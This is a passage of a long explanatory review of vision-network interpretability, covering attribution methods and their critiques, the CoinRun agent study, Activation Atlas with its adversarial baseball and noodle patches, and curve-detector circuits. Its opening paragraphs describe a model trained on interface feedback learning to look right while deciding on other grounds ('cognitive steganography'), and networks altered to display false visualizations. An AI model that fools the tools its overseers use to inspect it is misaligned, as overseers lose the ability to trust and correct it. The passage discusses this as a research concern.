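An interface that includes the network's weights could let people change the network as well as view it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied this idea to human oversight. Researchers had begun to train models on human feedback, where people judge a model's behaviour and training favours what they approve of. But a model can discriminate too subtly for a judge to object to any single answer, and a bad way of making decisions may do no visible harm in the situations that come up during training. Olah's group suggested that people could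 give feedback on the decision process as the interface displays it. Training could use this feedback directly, because gradients pass through nearly all of the techniques involved.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also warns of a danger in training that rewards a model for looking right in the interface. The model might learn to look right while basing its decisions on something else, a possibility that some researchers had discussed as "cognitive steganography". Geirhos and colleagues later showed that such a mismatch is possible by altering networks to display false images. They built the mismatch deliberately, so their result is not evidence about how often training would produce one.

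### Whether attribution can be trusted

The essay ends by raising two doubts about its methods, including whether neurons have a consistent meaning that the pictures capture. The experiments on feature visualization address this doubt. Olah's group acknowledged that InceptionV1 has polysemantic neurons, and suggested showing several diverse images for each or building the dictionary from rotated directions. They added that a neuron can be worth treating as a detector even if it makes mistakes.

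The other doubt is about attribution. Suppose that a later neuron responds only when ear and fur occur together:

output = max(0, ear + fur − 1)

When ear and fur are both 1, the output is 1. Activation times gradient credits each with 1, for a total of 2, which is twice the output. If the two are added one after the other, the credit depends on the order, a problem known as path-dependence. Fur gets all the credit if ear is added first, and ear gets it all if fur is added first. Integrated gradients, a method that the essay's reviewer Qiqi Yan had helped invent, raises both together from zero and averages the gradient along the way. Each then gets ½ and the total is right, but the equal split depends on choosing the straight path.

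Olah's group argued that path-dependence is not a concern between adjacent layers, where the relationship is almost linear. For layers farther apart, they said that in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output had seemed much more consistent than attribution to the pixels, but they gave no measurements.

Most of the evidence against attribution concerns pixels. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classify handwritten digits identically. One takes brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other on a scale from −1 to 0, with its constants adjusted to compensate. The two networks have the same gradients but different values for gradient times input. A pixel with a weight of 2 and a value of 0.5 gets an attribution of 1 in the first network. In the second, its value is −0.5 and its attribution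 is −1. Integrated gradients with an all-zero starting point had the same problem. The objection is weaker inside InceptionV1, where zero is a natural reference point because it means a detector did not fire. But using zero is still a choice, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of such methods to unstated choices of this kind.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random ones, block by block from the output down. A map that explains the network's decisions should then change greatly. Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, produced almost the same picture throughout. With gradient times input,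 a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map after several blocks had been randomized, although the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

That last result matters most here because the essay's formula is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer. A position with large activations can stand out in the heatmap even if the layers above contain nothing useful, so a plausible map is poor evidence that the attribution is correct. The signs of the attribution values are better evidence of what the network learned.

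The results of these tests depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), networks saw images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted that object and clearly differed from those of a random network, and even guided backpropagation passed. But Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, again found maps that mostly followed the image. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Networks trained on the 80/20 split relied on the watermark, and their AUROC score (0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it stopped being informative. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Its presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave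 that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

One method that works from a hidden layer did pass the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. GradCAM multiplies each channel of the last convolutional layer by that channel's average gradient and adds up the results, which makes it a close relative of the essay's spatial attribution. Its maps changed when the weights became random. They therefore depend on what the network has learned, but this doesn't show that the sizes of the attributions are right. Researchers who study language models have checked the sizes directly. In attribution patching, they estimate what would happen if a component had the activation a′ from another input instead of its own activation a:

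estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∂output/∂a

If a′ is zero, this is the essay's formula with the sign reversed. The true change is easy to measure by making the replacement and running the rest of the network. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates correlate weakly with the true changes (R² = 0.27) and tend to be about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) found that the estimates miss some important components, for instance where positive and negative effects cancel, but still beat the other shortcuts it compared. The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error on GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to curvature that a second-order term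 can correct.

These are transformers, so the figures don't apply to InceptionV1, but they show that moving from pixels to hidden layers is not enough to make the estimate accurate.

Integrated gradients get the total right, but a function of one variable shows why they aren't a safe replacement. Suppose that as x goes from 0 to 1, f rises steadily from 0 to 1, while g climbs from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Integrated gradients assign x a contribution of 1 in both cases, although at x = 1 a further increase would raise f and lower g. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If a method's attributions add up to the total and treat separate features separately, no rule for reading them is guaranteed to beat guessing about how the model responds to changes near the input. Plain gradients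 do better for tiny changes. The sign of the essay's attribution, which for a positive activation is the sign of the gradient, therefore correctly shows whether slightly more of a feature would help the class, but its size is a guess about what would happen if the feature disappeared.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended instead running the model many times with changed inputs. For a hidden layer, that means using attribution to pick a few channels that seem important, then altering them and seeing what the network does.

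### Understanding RL Vision: a test on a game-playing agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this with a network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for a reward. The network plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end. At each step the network receives one 64 × 64 pixel image and outputs an estimate of its chance of success, called the value function, and probabilities for its next action.

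Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers to find out which detections raised or lowered the value function. They then ran NMF on the attributions from a few thousand game images, so their groups stayed the same from image to image, unlike those in the 2018 essay. The interface's eight groups included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

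The interface helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. In one scene, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

To test whether the groups meant what they seemed to mean, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw group, the matrix

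P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes from an activation vector whatever lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They built P into the weights of the next layer, which then received no signal from that direction. They made a second edit for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by what it ran into:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
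|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and did no other measurable damage. The second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. These results are much stronger evidence than a heatmap because the interface led to a specific prediction that could have been wrong. They confirm what the directions detect and that the agent uses them, but not that the sizes of the attributions were accurate.

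As the last row shows, the edit increased collisions only about two-fifths as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface missed, and repeated editing could not make it more than roughly 50% blind to them without damaging other abilities.

Some attributions had the wrong sign, with a buzzsaw receiving positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspected that correlations in the game were the cause. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, so a network that should add 2% to its estimate there could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same effect. The attributions for these two networks would be very different, and neither would show what the agent is pursuing. When other researchers later moved the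 coin, CoinRun agents still headed for the end of the level.

The clearest features belonged to the layer that detects objects, and the arrangement of objects is exactly what CoinRun randomizes. From this Hilton and colleagues formed their diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops interpretable features of a certain kind, such as object detectors, when its training data vary enough in that respect, and not otherwise. With few levels, a network can memorize them and has no need for a general buzzsaw detector. They trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's eight features made sense. The averages were:

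| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements behind it are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

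Feature visualization by optimization produced only featureless clouds of colour past this network's first layer. Neither stronger random transformations nor other objectives helped, so the interface uses patches of real game images instead. Hilton and colleagues suspected that CoinRun requires so little visual ability that the network can rely on small configurations of pixels, which work within the game but behave unpredictably outside it. They retrained the network with randomly generated artwork to make the images more varied, but the visualizations still did not improve. They concluded that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

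## Activation Atlas (2019): a map of a whole layer

The images of 2017 and the interfaces of 2018 don't give an overview of a layer, because they explain only one neuron or one photograph at a time. Looking through all 512 channels of mixed4c would not show which combinations occur, and the layer rarely uses a channel by itself. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues compared neurons to letters of the alphabet, which give little idea of the words people make from them.

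In 2014 Andrej Karpathy arranged photographs in two dimensions so that those with similar activations lay close together. This gives an overview of a whole dataset, but viewers have to guess why neighbouring photographs produce similar activations. The activation atlas uses the same kind of layout but replaces the photographs with feature visualizations.

### From a million photographs to one map

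Making an atlas of one layer takes five steps:

1. Run a million random photographs from ImageNet's training set through InceptionV1. From each, keep the layer's activation vector at one random position away from the edges.
2. Place the million vectors on a plane with UMAP, a program that links each vector to its nearest neighbours in the full space and then looks for a flat layout in which linked vectors stay close.
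3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Optimize an image for each average and put it in the cell. Cells that hold more vectors can be drawn larger.
5. Label each cell with the class that its vectors supported most on average, using the attribution estimate from the 2018 essay.

*Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook released with the essay, does this on a smaller scale. It takes 100,000 vectors from mixed4c, which Carter and colleagues often found to be enough. UMAP uses 20 neighbours for each vector and compares vectors by angle, so v and 2v count as identical. The 20 × 20 grid averages 250 vectors per cell, and the notebook leaves out cells with ten or fewer. A typical picture in the atlas therefore represents patches from a few hundred different photographs.

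The labels are less reliable in the early layers. A texture without its surroundings doesn't consistently support any class, so the averages are tiny and the top class is fairly arbitrary.

### Rewarding the right angle

The activation grids of 2018 maximized the dot product h · v, where v is the target vector and h is the layer's response to the new image. An image can score well on this by exciting some of the right channels very strongly and ignoring the others. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

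(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ · ‖v‖)ⁿ

Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for eyes, and the average activation in some cell is v = (3, 4). Image A contains only eyes and produces h = (0, 10). Image B contains fur and eyes and produces h = (4, 4).

| Image | Dot product | Cosine | Score, n = 1 | Score, n = 2 | Score, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.80 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 16.4 |
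| B | 28 | 0.99 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 26.9 |

With the dot product alone, A scores higher than B, even though the cell's vectors contain nearly as much fur as eyes. B scores higher once n reaches 2. Strength still matters, because doubling h doubles the score at any n.

The images also improved when the group "unstretched" the activation space. If one channel typically fires at 10 and another at 1, the first dominates the dot product. The notebook multiplies the target by the inverse of a matrix that records how strongly channels fire together. If these two channels are unrelated, a target of (10, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), and each channel contributes equally to the dot product when it fires at its typical strength. Carter and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand why this helps.

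As with the 2017 recipe, the code differs a little from the formula. The notebook sets n to 4, but its "cosine similarity" is the average product of the entries divided by the magnitude of h alone, with any value below 0.1 raised to 0.1. When the value is raised to 0.1, the extra factor is constant, so the program just maximizes the dot product with the unstretched target. How often this happens depends on the scale of the activations.

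### What the maps showed

The atlas of mixed4c has animal heads at the top left, mostly generic eyes, noses and fur. Further down, the heads give way to backs, then to legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then to ground without any animal. Sand and rock shade into beaches and water. The water cells support the classes "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" without showing any of these animals. The map does not clearly separate lakes from oceans. The other side has text, which supports classes such as "menu" and "book jacket", and images of people, which support classes for what people wear, hold or do, such as "bow tie", "flute" and "basketball". Skin colour varies little among these people, and Carter and colleagues suspected that this reflected the training photographs. Round fruit is sorted mostly by colour.

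This answers the group's original question well. The network has so few classes for people that a list of its outputs would not suggest that a large region of mixed4c responds to them.

Comparing layers shows concepts separating. The mixed4a atlas has one vague mammal area. In mixed4b, animals and people are apart, with some fruit and other food between them, and by mixed4c each group has split into smaller peninsulas. Cells that support "cabbage" show unspecific textures in mixed3b and leaves of no particular plant in mixed4c. In mixed5b, as Carter's post on Google's blog describes, the leaves curl into balls. The changes in individual images are more convincing than those in the map's outline, because UMAP laid out each layer separately and the outline depends partly on UMAP's settings.

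The maps also show concepts merging. In mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate cells that both support "sandbar", while in mixed5b a single cell contains both. Carter and colleagues interpreted this as a new concept formed from old ones. But a position in mixed5b receives information from a larger part of the photograph, so one activation vector is more likely to cover both sand and water. The atlas would look much the same if the layer had only a sand detector and a water detector, and both fired at the same position.

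The group faded out every cell that did not support the class "fireboat". The cells that remained in mixed4d showed windows, cranes and water. The window cells supported "streetcar" even more than "fireboat", but the two classes differed in their surroundings, with buildings for the streetcar and water for the boat. This plausibly explains how the network tells them apart, though it rests on linear estimates of each cell's influence. The group then tested some predictions of this kind directly.

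### Maps for one class or two

A class activation atlas contains only the vectors that matter for one class, and two ways of choosing them give different maps. Filtering by rank keeps a vector if it supports the chosen class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps a vector if its support for the class is large, even if it supports another class more. In an invented example, a patch of plain blue water might add 0.2 to the "snorkel" logit and less to every other class, so it passes the rank filter. A fish might add 1.5 to "snorkel" and 3 to some kind of fish, so only the magnitude filter keeps it. The group usually got better layouts of these smaller, sparser collections from t-SNE, an older method than UMAP with a similar purpose.

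Class atlases often include the setting along with the object. The one for "red fox" has pointed ears, white snouts, woods and snow. The one for "ibex" has horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues positioned each vector horizontally by how much more it supported one class than the other, and used t-SNE only for the vertical position. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", something round, shiny and metallic appeared far to the scuba side. Its strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The network apparently used a locomotive detector to recognize air tanks.

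Activation Atlas uses the term "multi-use features" for detectors that respond to very different things that look alike. The polysemantic neuron for cats and cars is harder to explain, because nobody found a visual resemblance between the things that activate it.

### Turning a whale into a shark

In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", something like a baseball appeared on the shark side. It also appeared in the shark's own atlas for mixed5b, where its strongest attribution was to "baseball". Carter and colleagues guessed that one detector responded both to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark.

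Activation Atlas reports that pasting a small picture of a baseball into a photograph the network had labelled "grey whale" changed the top label to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top label became "baseball". Some made-up logits show how size can have this effect. Suppose the whale photograph starts with 10 for whale, 8 for shark and 2 for baseball, with shark already high because the photograph shows the sea. A small ball adds 7 to baseball and, through its stitching, 3 to shark, so shark leads with 11, against 10 for whale and 9 for baseball. If a larger ball adds twice as much, baseball leads with 16, against 14 for shark.

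Because one altered photograph could be a fluke, the group tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the class to be changed. The patches switched the label to the intended class in about two in five photographs. The success rate rose to about one in two when the group could choose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size. They also ran each test with a patch of random noise, to check that their patches did more than cover up evidence for the original class.

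The comparison of "frying pan" with "wok" was a different kind of case. Noodles appeared on the wok side, with their strongest attribution to "carbonara". Noodles don't look like woks, but the training photographs probably showed them in woks more often than in frying pans. In the photograph shown in the essay, noodles lowered the frying-pan score less than the other patches had lowered theirs. Carter and colleagues expected this because the noodle cells lay nearer the middle of the comparison. That one photograph may understate the effect, however. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, noodles in a corner fooled the network 45% of the time, while the best of the other patches reached 93%. OpenAI considered the noodles the more interesting case because relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer resembles the errors behind unfair or biased decisions.

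These experiments are the strongest evidence in the essay. People looked at an optimized picture, decided what it showed, predicted how ordinary photographs would change the network's answer, and were often right. In later occlusion tests on single channels, such pictures helped much less, but those participants had only a few seconds and no attributions.

The success rate applies only to patches that the group selected. They warned that many comparisons yield no such patch and that some icons have no effect, and they tested only InceptionV1. Noise is also a weak control for the claim that the stitching works because it resembles teeth. An orange, or a white ball without stitching, would have been a better one. The atlas helped by suggesting where to look for a classifier's weaknesses, but adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to fool a network, are far more reliable for attacking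 one.

The patches don't validate the atlas's layout. In a comparison of two classes, the informative axis is the difference in attribution, and the projection only spreads the pictures out vertically. The baseball could have appeared at any height and the prediction would have been the same.

### What the averages and the grid hide

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges the method's limits. An atlas can show only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so the sample has to resemble the images one cares about. It also doesn't show how activations are built from parts. A few hundred neurons can combine in an enormous number of ways, and a flat map has room for only a small selection of them. The atlas shows baseballs and open water, but it doesn't directly show what happens when both appear in the same photograph, which is what the patches exploited.

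Averaging can hide structure too. If half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10), their average is (5, 5), the same as in a cell where every vector is (5, 5). The optimized image for the mixed cell would show a blend that none of its patches contained. Smaller cells reduce the risk but produce too many images to look through. Carter and colleagues tried three clustering methods in place of the grid and, judging by eye, found the images worse.

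Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, objected that the atlas averages vectors after projecting them, when distortion may already have placed dissimilar vectors together. They instead grouped 300,000 activation vectors in the full space. Their method sorts the vectors by magnitude into 70 overlapping ranges, finds clusters within each range, and draws a line between clusters that share members. The result is a graph with branches and loops.

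In mixed4c, Rathore and colleagues found a cluster of 381 vectors whose top classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". One branch led from it to animal legs and another to human faces. This makes sense of the mixture, since photographs of rugby players contain both legs and faces, elephants have legs, and wigs appear with faces. When the researchers marked the same vectors on UMAP and t-SNE maps, the points were scattered. They then applied a simple linear projection to about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region, and it separated the branches from their neighbours. So the structure seems to be real, and an atlas could easily miss it. The graph also depends on settings, though, including the width of the ranges and the distance that counts as close, and the published examples are ones the researchers found interesting.

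### How far to trust a flat map

Biologists use the same projections to map cells by the activity of thousands of genes, and have argued about them for years. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection to two dimensions. On a scale where 0 means identical neighbours and 1 means none in common, the average was consistently above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours stayed the same. Groups of cells that were all close together in the full space looked the same on the map as groups that were all far apart. Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

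Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, answered another argument from the same paper. Chari and Pachter had also forced the data into the shape of an elephant, and this layout did as well as UMAP and t-SNE when judged by distances between cell types and the spread within them. Lause and colleagues confirmed the result but objected that these two measures don't show whether a map keeps neighbours and cell types together. Every method they tested kept fewer than 40% of cells' ten nearest original neighbours. But over 90% of a cell's neighbours on the UMAP and t-SNE maps shared its type, compared with less than 62% on the elephant. Most of the type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured this result, but a simulated dataset with known types led to the same conclusion. They recommended using the maps to form hypotheses and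 checking them in the full space.

The cells of an activation atlas are not activations, but a region full of animal heads probably still reflects a group of similar vectors. The region's position relative to the fruit means much less. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes the relative positions of clusters in UMAP and t-SNE as largely arbitrary, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret them anyway. Carter and colleagues traced one path from a few pieces of fruit to many and another from a single person to a crowd. These paths are somewhere between regions and relative positions in how much they mean. Carter and colleagues said they did not know what the paths looked like in the original space.

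For t-SNE, which drew the class atlases, there is also a proof that a plot can greatly exaggerate how separate its clusters are. The method turns distances d into weights, so that the weight of point j as a neighbour of point i is

exp(−d[i, j]² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−d[i, k]² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over all other points k, and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts. Add the same constant to every squared distance, and the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor, which cancels. Now take two clusters with distances of 1 inside each and 3 between them. The squares are 1 and 9. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.44. The clusters have almost disappeared, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to show that even a perfectly clustered plot doesn't reveal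 how strong the clusters were. They also proved that t-SNE cannot place one point far away from all the rest, so a class atlas is a poor place to look for outliers.

Better software can remove only some of these problems. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that for the overwhelming majority of possible neighbour relations among n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the logarithm of n. The neighbour relations among a trained network's activations are not drawn at random from all the possibilities, so they may need fewer dimensions, but two are unlikely to be enough for a million vectors.

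### Maps since 2019

Carter and colleagues thought their atlases were inadequate for improving a network, partly because two atlases cannot be compared. Similar features appear in unrelated positions, whether the atlases come from two layers or two slightly different networks. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021) addresses this with an interactive display that aligns the maps of different layers and architectures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a separate model, trained on several kinds of data, to turn each neuron's examples into a vector that represents their meaning. This puts neurons from different networks in one searchable space without any need for alignment.

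Most newer maps show the features of sparse autoencoders instead of averaged activations. This partly restores the lost composition, because each activation is then a sum of a few features and each feature has its own point on the map. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maps 32,000 features of the vision transformer DINOv2. Colouring the map by each feature's importance to a task showed that classifying images draws on features from all over the map, while estimating depth and outlining objects use smaller areas. The researchers noted that UMAP preserves only local geometry and checked the pattern in the full space. There, the 100 most important features for each task pointed in more similar directions than random ones.

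Researchers have made similar maps of language models. PAIR, a research group at Google, published a map of 16,384 features from a Gemma model. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) let users browse clusters of features for things like programming, physics, cognitive biases and the sounds of words. Features for formatting markers and for text repeated in every chat appeared apart from most of the others. Goodfire suggested that these features may have unusually large magnitudes, or that the model may have memorized the repeated text, but the map alone wasn't enough to tell which explanation was right. The company retired the interface in February 2026.

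Features can be harder to map than activations. Sparse autoencoders tend to find directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so vectors of length 1 in those directions are all about √2 apart, and the distances give a layout program little information about where to place them. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports this problem in two models of gene activity. The average cosine between features was 0.0007, and UMAP produced a shapeless cloud. Linking features that were active together gave a usable map. Clear clusters from a layout program would not necessarily have been more informative, since Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can produce any of its possible plots from points that are almost equally far apart.

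In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a complete map of a language model's features is too crowded and distorted to be useful, and that many of the features are of low quality anyway. Their tool instead starts from a list of concepts chosen by people and retrieves the matching features. Next to a UMAP view, it draws a graph built in the full space, much like the one Rathore's group used. In one case, two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the full space, but UMAP distorted their closeness. In another, the graph placed sugar, honey and bees together at the border between food and animals.

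The newest maps cover a single concept. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), Fel, Kowal and Byun represented a feature as a small region with several dimensions instead of a single direction. For an image generator, they laid a grid over the region for "hat" and made an image at each point, so that the brim, crown and orientation change gradually from one tile to the next. The grid looks like a corner of the 2019 atlas, but the projection starts from far fewer dimensions. The features they found in DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, mostly had two to four dimensions, whereas an activation vector in mixed4c has 512.

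## Zoom In (2020): from pictures of neurons to the weights between them

A network's weights determine how it computes a layer's features from the layer below. An activation atlas doesn't show this computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah's group began to interpret the weights directly.

### Giving both ends of a weight a meaning

A weight of 0.4 from channel 89 of one layer to channel 136 of the next means that the earlier channel excites the later one, but this is of little use unless you know what the two channels detect. Researchers had often published pictures of first-layer weights, because those connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the input image, but they rarely looked at the weights of deeper layers.

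In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared the problem to reading a program in which every variable has a question mark for a definition. The pictures of every channel in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* supplied the missing names. Once the neurons at both ends of a weight have pictures, the weight can be read as a statement such as "a wheel in the lower half of the window excites the car detector". The earlier essays also provided ways to check the names, mainly diverse visualizations and dataset examples, but they did not solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, which have no single correct name.

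Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that they knew of no one before the circuits project who had mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. Many of their tools came from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, applied to weights instead of activations. For example, a neuron has a list of weights to all input channels at each position in its window, and optimization can turn each list into an image, as it does for an activation vector. For a car neuron in InceptionV1, the resulting grid of images shows windows above wheels.

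### Three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues built *Zoom In* around three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called this universality.

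A circuit here is a part of the network, with features as its nodes and the weights between them as its edges. If the features are single neurons in adjacent layers, the edge is simply the weight in the network's table W. If they are directions n₁ and n₂, the edge is

n₁ W n₂ᵀ

which adds up the weights between all the neurons involved, in proportion to each neuron's share in the two directions.

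The group labelled the claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also prove false. They also meant their claims partly as advice about how to study networks. They acknowledged that other researchers had already suggested versions of the claims about features and universality. They thought circuits research could survive if universality proved false, but it would have to concentrate on a few important models, much as anatomists would have to concentrate on a few species if every species had a completely unrelated body plan.

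### Seven arguments about curve detectors

The main test case was a family of neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, and many doubt that they contain detectors for things like ears. Curves lie between the two. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect them:

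| Argument | What the group found | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images reliably show curves | Visualization |
| Dataset examples | The most exciting photographs contain curves at the expected orientation, and moderately exciting ones contain flatter or tilted curves | Photographs |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite each neuron only near its own orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners have little effect | Drawings |
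| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next in the family starts | Rotated photographs |
| Implementation | The weights into the neurons form a procedure for detecting curves | Weights |
| Use | Later neurons that rely on them detect things with curves, such as circles and spirals | Weights |
| Handwritten circuit | A copy with weights set by hand responds much like the original | Weights |

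The arguments from implementation and use still depend partly on visualization, because a researcher has to know what the neighbouring neurons detect before reading the weights. The handwritten circuit is a more independent test, since a misunderstanding of the neighbours would probably produce a copy that doesn't work. Olah wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the result with InceptionV1 and found that the handwritten neurons approximated the trained ones over a range of radii and orientations. The comparison used drawn curves, so the match may not hold for photographs.

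In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at the photographs for one neuron, channel 379 of mixed3b. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron. When the neuron fired strongly, the patch nearly always contained a suitable curve. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the patches that Cammarata would have called curves excite it weakly or not at all.

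The group therefore weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the neuron's average output:

contribution = activation × probability of that activation

By this measure, an activation of 10 that occurs in 10% of patches counts as much as an activation of 100 that occurs in 1%. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total, a modest share for a curve detector. The group explained the rest as labelling errors and noisy images, and attribution revealed faint curves in many patches that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. But someone also had to judge those attribution images by eye, so 55% is the firmer figure.

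Drawings gave clearer results because the group could control their shape. Some drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so these neurons do detect curves, though in a fragile way.

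Olah and colleagues accepted that the seven arguments together don't rule out a rare second cause of firing, but the arguments make it unlikely that the neurons respond mainly to something that just happens to accompany curves.

### From early curves to better curves

The layer before, mixed3a, already contains simpler curve detectors. Each connects to a curve detector in mixed3b through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position in the later neuron's window. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid themselves form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. An invented grid for a curve shaped like an arch might look like this, with the offsets from the centre of the window along the top and side:

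| | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **−1** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that an arch passes through the window and the early detector fires with strength 1 at each of the five positive positions. The later neuron then receives

1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6

A straight edge along the top row might excite the early detector half as much at every position. It would contribute only

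0.5 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0) = 2

The early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arch, so its firing there would reduce the later detector's activation. Cammarata and colleagues found that curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not. The negative weights may explain this difference.

If the later neuron responds most strongly to a curve at a different angle, the pattern of weights rotates with it. Olah and colleagues called this equivariance. It makes the circuit much easier to study, because one pattern describes the connections of a whole family of neurons. It is also some evidence that the pattern is not an accident, since the training procedure did not explicitly require the weights to be rotated copies of one another.

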